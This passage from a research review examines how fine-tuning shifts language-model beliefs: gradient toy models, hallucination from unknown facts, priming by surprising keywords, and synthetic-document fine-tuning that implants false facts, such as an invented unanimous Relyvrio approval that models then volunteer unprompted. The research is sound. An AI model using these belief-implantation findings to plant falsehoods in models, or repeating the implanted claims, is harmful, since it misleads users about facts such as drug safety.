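where qⱼ is rival j's share of the remaining probability. The second bracket is 2 when one rival has all of it and about 1.01 when 99 rivals share it equally. So the model that is sure of 350°F moves almost twice as fast as the model that has no idea, even though both find 450°F equally implausible. The natural guess about uncertain beliefs predicts the reverse.

The size of the push depends on the loss. If the loss were 1−p instead of −log p, the push would be p(1−p), or about 0.01 for an answer that starts at 1% and 0.21 for one that starts at 30%, so training would hardly move implausible answers at first. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a loss that shifts between these two forms according to how concentrated the model's predictions are. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also weakens updates when the training target contradicts a confident prior, because it identifies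 such conflicts as a primary source of forgetting. Large updates may also make surprising words more likely to appear later in unrelated answers.

Reinforcement learning works differently again, because it rewards answers the model produces itself. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training data, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning reduced the small probability the models had given to switching by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. In supervised fine-tuning, the training text supplies the unlikely answer every time,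 so the model doesn't have to produce it first.

The toy model leaves out much of what happens in real fine-tuning. A real model stores many facts in the same weights, so changing one answer can help or hinder another. Only a few of the hundreds of tokens in a synthetic document state the false claim, and ordinary web pages in the training mix may counteract them. Common optimisers also rescale each update using the size of recent gradients, so the step need not be proportional to 1−p. The 360 statements in the LessWrong study were not training targets, so the equations apply to them only if training on a fact shifts belief in its implications in much the same way as belief in the fact itself.

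### The level of a belief and the change in it

A correlation between a prior and a change in belief can be misleading because the change is the final score minus the prior. Any quirk that raises the prior also lowers the change. The final score contains whatever remains of the prior, so the two tend to correlate positively.

For the six false facts in the LessWrong study, the rank correlation between prior and change is −0.77, while the correlation between prior and final score is +0.90. Six scores can't establish a general rule, but they show that the facts with the lowest priors can move a long way and still end up lowest. The positive correlations in the appendix by Slocum and colleagues concern final belief, so they do not conflict with the LessWrong result.

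Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients whose pressure was highest at the start. The pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the general formula. If a is the standard deviation of the starting scores, b that of the final scores and r the correlation between the two, then

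correlation of start with change = (rb − a) / √(a² + b² − 2rab).

If the final scores have the same spread as the starting scores but are unrelated to them, r is 0 and the formula gives −0.71, slightly stronger than the −0.67 in the LessWrong study.

The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to the study's rank correlations. If the starting and final scores were equally spread out, the −0.67 for implied statements would require an r of about 0.10, meaning that fine-tuning had almost completely reshuffled those statements. The −0.39 for negations would require an r of about 0.70. But −0.67 can also arise when r is 0.70 and the final scores are about a quarter less spread out than the starting ones.

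A negative correlation between a starting value and its later change is not always an artefact of the subtraction used to calculate the change. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) studied a similar dispute about stroke patients, where those with the worst initial impairment seemed to improve the most. They argue that a change in the spread of scores points to something beyond the subtraction, and they found evidence in several datasets that the stroke pattern was real. Comparing the spread of the implied statements before and after training would help show whether the correlation in the LessWrong study is an artefact.

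Even a real reduction in spread might depend little on how firmly the model held each belief. The ceiling on scores could contribute, since a statement that starts at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Regression to the mean could also contribute. Some statements get extreme scores partly because the probe picks up accidents of wording, and those scores are likely to become less extreme once fine-tuning disturbs the activations.

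A third possibility is that fine-tuning weakens the model's distinction between true and false statements in general. The researcher tested this with 40 plain statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China. Before fine-tuning, the average scores for true and false statements were 0.88 apart in the 8B model. After training on the three false facts, the gap was 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67. It also shrank in the 3B model, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, and retraining the probes did not remove the effect. Training the 8B model on dialogues about booking trips left the gap at 0.88, but training it on mathematics problems cut it to 0.75. The gap can therefore shrink without false training data, and a large change of subject may be enough.

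The control statements went through the same probe and the same subtraction without showing any trend, which counts against the idea that subtraction alone produced the pattern. However, as Chiolero and colleagues explain, the artefact grows as the correlation between the first and second measurements falls, and in the 8B model the controls barely moved. If their before-and-after correlation was 0.98 with equal spread, subtraction would produce a correlation of only −0.10, which would be easy to miss among so few statements. The controls are stronger evidence in the 3B model, where they did move. But the 40 plain statements were also unrelated to the implanted facts, and their scores did drift towards the middle.

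A better control would be to score the same implied statements in the model trained on trip-booking dialogues. If the low-scoring statements rose there too, the implanted fact could not be the reason. The study could also use the method Clifton and Clifton recommend and predict the final score from the prior and the treatment together, with the kind of statement as the treatment. As it stands, the study gives reasonable evidence that a firm prior does not prevent a related belief from changing, but only weak evidence that firmness makes a belief easier to change.

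### Twenty heads in forty tosses

How far a belief moves may also depend on its evidence weight, which a pair of coins can illustrate. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. An observer who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely predicts heads with probability

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2),

which is 0.5 for both coins. After one more head, the prediction rises to 0.60 for the first coin but only to 0.51 for the second. The first belief has less evidence weight. The toy model of training would treat the two beliefs alike, because its push depends only on p.

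In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep track of how much evidence supports a belief. They prompted nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, with either a full record of a coin's tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses, measured how far each model's estimate moved, and used this to calculate how many new tosses the earlier belief was worth. For an ideal observer, a belief based on 64 tosses is worth 64.

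Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them and as 9 to 151 when it summarised them. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct test on six of the models, the researchers picked records and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. The estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far in four models, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far in a fifth, and the two moved about equally in the sixth. The wording of the question also mattered. For the 397-billion-parameter model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as 9 when the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

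Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep an answer without its evidence and recover the evidence by rereading the prompt. Two further results support this. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote out the counts, and 64 tosses became worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The researchers also installed the answer that a record would have produced by steering, which changes a model's activations directly. In both 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses largely erased the steered answer, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A third model, however, kept the steered answer about as well as one based on real tosses.

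Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether any of this carries over to it. A fine-tuned model cannot reread its training documents, so an implanted belief might resemble a steered one, where the model gives the intended answer but has little to support it. But training on many varied documents may leave more in the weights than an answer, and SDF models often defend their implanted facts in debate.

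The closest evidence from experiments that change a model's weights comes from *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on web text, then on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. Some models had also seen part of the music data during the first stage. After the music stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well, but those with early exposure forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. This advantage remained when every model saw the same total amount of music text, so it did not come only from extra data. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar benefit. Models that perform equally well can therefore differ in how much they resist later training, just as equal estimates of a coin's bias can be based on different numbers of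 tosses. But these experiments measured whole subjects instead of single facts, and the chemistry text didn't contradict what the models had learned about music.

The amount of earlier training may also matter. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their original behaviour, an effect it calls elasticity and links to model size and the amount of pretraining data. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with more alignment training performed better at first but deteriorated faster when trained in the opposite direction. If evidence weight depended only on the number of examples, more alignment training should have made the models more stable. However, the experiments concern behaviour such as style and safety, and factual beliefs may respond differently.

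Studies of individual facts give little support to the idea that more evidence makes a belief more stable. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that, in all four models it tested, popular facts were more likely than obscure ones to flip from correct to incorrect after an update to a nearby fact. Popular facts presumably have more evidence behind them, but they also have more connections through which an update can reach them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 catalogued gene-function terms whose identifiers a model already knew. During fine-tuning, the model began to get 24 of the identifiers wrong. Neither the terms' frequency in the scientific literature nor a measure of the model's latent knowledge significantly predicted how quickly this happened, although 43 terms are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

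*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) varied the training data for one fact and then trained the model on ten more. Changing how the model learned the first fact altered its retention by only −2.4 percentage points (interval −9.2 to 4.1), but training the later facts on varied examples helped the model keep the first one. How well a belief survives may therefore depend more on the later training than on the belief itself.

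A model's training history may be a better predictor of how easily a belief changes than the amount of evidence for it. *LMEnt* (2025) checked a 1-billion-parameter model at six points during its original training and counted how often each answer changed between right and wrong. The more often an answer had changed, the easier it was to change later through the prompt. This result would be expected if unstable answers had little evidence weight, but the test did not fine-tune the model.

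Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw the opposite in their puzzle models, again with evidence in the prompt. The researchers wrote all 9 million training games, so they knew exactly how often each rule had appeared. Each time a tool failed, the models changed their beliefs less if they had seen its rule in only 900 games. Perhaps that was too few to learn what a failure meant. A model with little experience of a subject may be slow to change its beliefs because it doesn't recognise the evidence against them.

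Li and colleagues propose testing this more directly by fine-tuning two models to give the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other on the target probability itself, and then comparing how quickly each revises it. A related experiment suggests that the kind of training data can matter. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, compared two versions of a model that recommends flights by learning a user's preferences over several rounds. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the flights that users preferred. The first matched the ideal assistant's choice 84% of the time and the second 69%. But the two versions did not start from the same predictions, so the experiment can't show whether equally confident beliefs would have moved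 by different amounts.

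## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know?

Fine-tuning data often contains unfamiliar knowledge, meaning true facts that the model could not have stated beforehand, such as the location of an obscure town. A developer who trains on these facts isn't trying to change any of the model's beliefs, but the training can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, a term for any fluent but false answer. Their experiments show how quickly a model learns a fact when it has no earlier answer to replace, and which existing beliefs the training damages.

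### Four grades of knowledge

The standard experiment comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata. The researchers asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. This gave 170 answers per question, and they used these to sort the questions into four grades.

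- Highly known (24% of questions): the top answer is right every time.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer is right with some sets of examples and wrong with others. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is right, and sometimes Belmopan.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

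They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on facts outside the training set. The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. The damage came with longer training, as the model learned them too. A simple regression describes it well (R² = 0.86):

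accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. By this formula, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts scores about 44%, and one that has learned only unknown facts scores about 29%. The harm also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training data, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there (−3.0).

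The researchers also trained on one grade at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Trained on | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
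| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix of grades | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Fine-tuning worked best on facts the model maybe knew. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts by about ten points, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. This is presumably because it trains the model to retrieve facts that it has stored but doesn't always produce.

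Gekhman's team tested only one model, but the main result has held up in newer ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, report that five Llama models did up to 14% worse after training on 1,920 examples than after training on 240, and that performance varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts.

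### Guessing, or ignoring the name in the question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model how to guess. The model has no stored link between an unfamiliar question and its answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. Its best "blind guess" is the single distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples,

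P_guess = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the training answer for unfamiliar example i. In ordinary fine-tuning this is simply the mix of answers found in those examples.

The researchers tested the idea on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. In one training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The fine-tuned model's predictions approached the same split as test questions became less familiar, but it still favoured the right letter on familiar questions. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, and declined when declining scored 0.

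This explains what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy in Gekhman's experiment fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known facts, for which the model had the answers.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) propose a mechanism for that loss in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. A question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" contains a subject (Wallock) and a relation (occupation). A model can answer from what it has stored about the subject, or it can attend to the relation alone and give a common occupation such as actor. If it has stored little about Wallock, training on this question shifts its attention from the subject to the relation. The shift then applies to every question about occupations, even when the model has stored a lot about the person.

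Ghosal and colleagues worked this out in a transformer with a single layer. They define the salience of a fact as

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s),

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that stores the facts. Salience grows with the number of times the model saw the fact in its original training. The model starts to answer wrongly when its attention to the subject drops below d/S, for some constant d, so facts with low salience are the first to go. The facts remain in W throughout, and the model has only stopped using them.

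A test of this in Llama 7B used questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", split into one half about popular subjects and one half about obscure ones. Both halves taught the same answers in the same proportions. On questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the model trained on obscure ones scored 37.4%. The gap was widest for less popular test subjects, so even a developer who mainly cares about obscure facts may do better to train on famous ones.

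These scores are consistent with both accounts, because a model that had learned to guess "actor" for unfamiliar people would also do worse on obscure test questions. The attention measurements are better evidence. The model trained on obscure subjects attended less to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the attention account more directly. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which every fact of one kind, such as majors, was about people it had never seen. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for people the model did know, and its attention to the names fell too. A small number of unknown facts did much more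 harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind.

Adding a penalty to keep the model's attention outputs close to their original values reduced its errors. But on one set of real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the subject names fell further than it had without the penalty. Reduced attention to these names is therefore probably part of the explanation for the errors, but not all of it.

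The errors also spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. When the researchers rewrote a reasoning task in similar words but with a different meaning, training on unknown facts in the original task lowered accuracy on the rewritten one by 16.6%. When they used different words with the same meaning, accuracy fell by only 6.7%. This is a loss of correct answers, unlike priming, in which a word from the new text appears in unrelated answers.

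### New facts that resemble old ones

Kaplan's team compared these explanations with a third, interference between similar facts. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. At a million facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points with the random identifiers.

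The model knew nothing about either set, so both should have done similar damage if the only problem were learning to answer without support. Ghosal's mechanism doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because a random identifier is no more salient than "Bergadena". The model could not simply have run out of room, since a million facts fit with hardly any loss when their names were random. However, a model can easily distinguish identifiers from names, so it may have learned to guess, or to ignore the subject, only when it sees an identifier. Either reading fits an experiment with partly garbled names, in which the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations.

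Some of the lost facts are still in the weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of real facts it had previously answered correctly. Recall of the real facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and later declined slowly. The researchers argue that early training moves the representations of all facts together towards the new answers, which hides the old answers but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift hinders it, and training partly reverses the shift.

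The old facts did not recover when the new facts were about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. Even then, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

Gekhman and Kaplan saw a gradual decline in recall instead of a collapse and recovery. This may be because their old and new facts had the same kinds of answer. In a small transformer that Palit and colleagues trained from scratch, recall also declined steadily when the new answers overlapped with those of all the old facts.

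### Filtering, abstaining and staying close to the old model

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or to remove unknown facts from the data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took the second approach and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

Another option is to keep the unknown questions but train the model to answer them with "I don't know". Gekhman's team did this with a training set that was half unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8%, both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. Without the relabelling, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points. However, at the best stopping point, the model trained with relabelling answered only 58.7% of the questions. It got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it must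 have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. The "I don't know" labels also have to go on questions the model doesn't know. When Kang and colleagues attached the same number of labels to questions at random, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates.

Developers who do want the model to learn the new facts can put a small set of known facts at the end of training, as Dang and colleagues did. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. Kaplan's team used self-distillation, which penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a frozen earlier copy. This cut the drop in accuracy on highly known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalising changes to the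 weights helped much less, as did LoRA. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, self-distillation reduced the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. The problem still arises under standard methods, and *InstructReplay* (2026) treats slow learning and added hallucination as established drawbacks of teaching a model new facts.

### A missing answer and a rival answer

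In Gekhman's experiment, the model often had no earlier belief about the unknown facts. Its slow learning of them therefore does not necessarily show resistance to changing a belief. When asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, while the correct answer was Hubbard County. The model learned known facts quickly because it could already produce the answers.

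The four grades therefore measure the prior plausibility of true facts by recording how often the model gives the answer it will later be trained on. They don't measure prior uncertainty, because a question counts as unknown whether the model always gives the same wrong name or answers differently every time.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* found that a Llama model learned facts faster if it already gave the right answer a small probability. The study trained the model on the code numbers of 800 medical terms. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn a code it had produced at least once in 50 random attempts before training, compared with 11.4 for the other codes. When more than a tenth of the attempts had been right, it needed about one pass. The model also began to give correct codes for 22 of 379 terms that were not in its training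 data, mostly terms for which it had occasionally produced the right code before. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found numerical facts significantly harder to teach than facts about categories or emotions, so part of the slowness may be due to the codes being numbers rather than to the model's prior beliefs.

In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) compared learning new facts with replacing existing ones in the small models GPT-2 and GPT-J. They taught a model 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more that were either new or in conflict with something it had learned. Full fine-tuning took twice as many passes for the conflicting facts as for the new ones. After ordinary training on new facts, the smallest model still recalled about 93% of the original 2,000. After training on conflicting facts, recall of the unrelated original facts fell below 60%, even when only 10 to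 100 facts were in conflict. Larger models may be less prone to this loss, since the Llama models in the LessWrong study still separated most plain truths from falsehoods after training on a false fact.

The same contrast appears when the new information is in the prompt. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% on problems whose premises added information. When the premises contradicted what the model knew, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

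So a rival belief does slow learning, but the extra passes may reflect the new answer's lower starting probability rather than a separate resistance from the old one. A model that has just learned that someone's mother tongue is French gives every other language almost no probability, while a model that has never heard of the person may spread its probability over many languages, including the one it is about to learn. That would fit with the toy model of training, where a single firm rival made the new answer rise faster, because the toy model compared new answers with the same starting probability. It would also explain why invented events after the knowledge cutoff are comparatively easy to implant. Clemente and colleagues did not compare facts with equal starting probabilities, so their results can't settle this.

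### Which known facts does the model lose?

If weakly held beliefs are the easiest to overwrite, accuracy should fall more on maybe-known facts than on highly known ones when a model learns something else. Kaplan's team found this in all three of their models. In the smallest, accuracy fell by about 21 points on maybe-known facts and 13 on highly known ones. In the other two, it fell by 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts and 11 to 12 on highly known ones.

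They also derive a formula that makes the natural guess precise. If m is the margin by which a stored answer beats its closest rival before training, the probability of losing the fact is roughly

g( m / (η√(S/d)) ), with g decreasing,

where η is the learning rate, d is the dimension of the representations and S now stands for the total squared overlap between the fact's subject and the subjects of the new facts. The disturbance in the denominator doesn't depend on m. A weakly held fact is pushed no harder than a firm one, but it takes a smaller push to change the answer.

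Gekhman's results only partly support the guess that less certain beliefs are easier to overwrite. When the training set had the natural mix of grades, longer training lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on maybe-known facts and 2.5 on highly known ones, as the guess predicts. When the training set had only unknown facts, the order reversed, and accuracy fell by 39.8 points on highly known facts and 16.3 on maybe-known ones. Higher starting accuracy on the highly known facts doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the model also lost a larger share of its correct answers on them (42%, compared with 31% on maybe-known facts). Perhaps a model that sees no known facts in training stops using what it has stored, and the maybe-known answers that survive are those that a generic guess gets right.

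Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to below 5% when it trained only on highly known facts, even though this training taught it nothing new. Its accuracy barely changed when the training set also included unknown facts.

Prior belief also explains none of the difference in damage between the realistic names and the random identifiers. The real places in that test were all highly known, yet the damage ranged from almost nothing to 39 points depending on what the new facts resembled. In all these experiments, no training example contradicted the lost facts. Weakly held facts are often easier to lose by accident, but these experiments don't show that they are easier to replace with a particular falsehood.

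## Which new facts spread furthest into unrelated answers?

When a model learns a new fact, some of its other answers should change. A model that comes to believe cakes bake at 450°F should also expect bakery ovens to wear out sooner, but it should not start recommending 450°F for saunas. Experiments suggest that a fact the model previously found implausible is more likely to appear in unrelated answers, whereas one it found plausible more reliably changes the answers that should change.

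### Vermilion water

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one text at a time and then checked whether a keyword from it appeared in unrelated answers. Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, ten from each of 11 categories. The categories range from plain facts and dull stories to fantastical tales, falsehoods and randomly shuffled words. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

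The researchers inserted each text while training a model on either instruction-following examples or Wikipedia. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then had the model complete other sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". After learning the text about joy, a model answered that polluted water is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" for sand and human skin. The new word often displaced an answer that the model had previously given with high certainty.

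The priming score measures how much more likely the keyword has become in these other sentences:

S_prime = average over openings T of [ P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T) ].

Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.02 in a sentence about sand and from 0.0002 to 0.01 in one about water. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the score is 125. A score of 1 would mean no change on average. The memorisation score is the same kind of ratio for the text the model trained on:

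S_mem = P_after(keyword | the text before it) / P_before(keyword | the text before it).

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. A text about a colour still affected sentences about countries or jobs, but much less than it affected sentences about colours.

### Surprise predicts priming

Sun's team compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length and readability, the model's overall loss on the text, and the entropy and probability of the keyword in context. Keyword probability had the strongest average correlation with the logarithm of the priming score. Less probable keywords were primed more, and there was very little priming when the probability was above about one in a thousand.

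The researchers found the relationship in all three model families they tested, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held in a larger PaLM 2 model and in FLAN, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Three copies of a text among fewer than 500 training examples, presented once every 20 batches, were enough to produce it. When the researchers inserted two texts on different themes at once, each primed about as strongly as it did alone.

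The relationship was much weaker when the text was put in the prompt instead, and the model was told that the story was true and invited to draw consequences. Surprise therefore seems to matter mainly when training changes the weights.

Rare words could have produced part of the correlation across all 1,320 texts by arithmetic alone. A word with a starting probability of one in a million can become a million times more likely, but one that starts at one in a hundred can become only a hundred times more likely. Rare words also tend to be improbable in whatever text contains them. The researchers also plotted each keyword separately, which removes this problem. All 110 texts that contain "vermilion", for example, share the same starting probabilities in the test sentences, so their scores can differ only because of what each text did to the model. The relationship held across the keywords.

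A large ratio can reflect a tiny change in probability. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, but the model will still hardly ever write the word. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled the model's continuations, and found that the keyword appeared more often after training on texts where it had been surprising.

Surprise may not be the only factor in how far a fact spreads. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study that also used Outlandish, found that facts conflicting with common knowledge primed unrelated answers more than mundane or shuffled texts did. Shuffling makes words hard to predict, so if surprise were all that mattered, shuffled texts should prime strongly too. Models also remembered the conflicting facts for tens of thousands of training steps but forgot the mundane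 and shuffled texts much sooner.

### Does memorising a text cause the priming?

Surprising texts may spread further because the model has to change more to learn them. Raising a keyword's probability from one in 100,000 to near certainty increases its log-probability by 11.5, five times the increase needed from one in ten. The model stores its other answers in the same weights, so a larger change could disturb more of them. This is consistent with the toy model of training, in which the answers that start with the lowest probability move furthest in log-odds.

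Sun's team tested the explanation by tracking memorisation and priming scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts with larger rises in memorisation also tended to have larger rises in priming. Llama and Gemma showed no such link, even though surprise predicted their priming too. The link also differed significantly in FLAN, which has the same architecture as PaLM 2, so architecture alone can't explain the differences between models. The researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

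### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tried this with "stepping-stone" rewriting, which keeps a text's content but leads up to the keyword with explanations and a related word. One original text reports a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewrite first describes them as bright red-orange instead of yellow, then calls the colour vermilion.

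They applied this to 48 texts, the four that had primed most for each keyword. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 75%, and the model still memorised the original text. Some decline was likely after any rewriting, because the texts were chosen for their extreme scores, which were partly luck. However, plain paraphrases and texts that spelled out the consequences of the claim reduced priming less, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

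Rewriting the text provides the best evidence that surprise causes priming, because it changes the keyword's probability without changing the claim. However, the score counts only the exact keyword, so it would miss spread to other words, such as the model calling sand "red-orange" after training on the rewritten text. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms.

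The researchers found the other remedy by accident while testing how much of a weight update they could throw away. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming, but keeping the next-largest 15% instead reduced priming. They therefore reversed normal practice by undoing the largest 8% of the changes and keeping the rest. This preserved memorisation of the text and did not worsen the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Undoing only the largest 4% reduced priming mildly. Similarly, Palit and colleagues found that removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts a model had lost.

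The table shows the results by model, with median reductions in the priming score.

| Model | Does surprise predict priming? | Does priming rise with memorisation? | Reduction from stepping-stone rewriting | Reduction from undoing the largest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | Yes | Yes | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | About 50% | About 70% |
| Llama 7B | Yes | No | About 50% | About 50% |

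*How New Data Pollutes LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun et al., 2024), a workshop version of the study, reports similar reductions in priming, 50% to 75% from rewriting and 50% to 95% from undoing the largest changes. Much of the priming can remain, since a keyword that a text made 100 times more likely would still be 50 times more likely after a 50% reduction. The models were also all small, and the Gemma and Llama models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

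### Models that keep changing the subject

Slocum and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on synthetic documents bring up the implanted subject even when the user has not asked about it. One of the false facts they implanted was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. Its approval was actually controversial, and the drug was later recalled.

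The researchers asked questions that varied in how closely they related to this subject. When asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model gave Relyvrio as an example and cited an invented 37% reduction in functional decline. It also mentioned the drug when a user asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. When a user asked for help with the emotional side of a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model invented a doctor whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing the Relyvrio results.

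The test counted any mention of the drug, accurate or not, so it measures how prominent the subject has become, not whether the model believes the claim. In another test that supports this distinction, the researchers told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but did so about as often when told the information was true.

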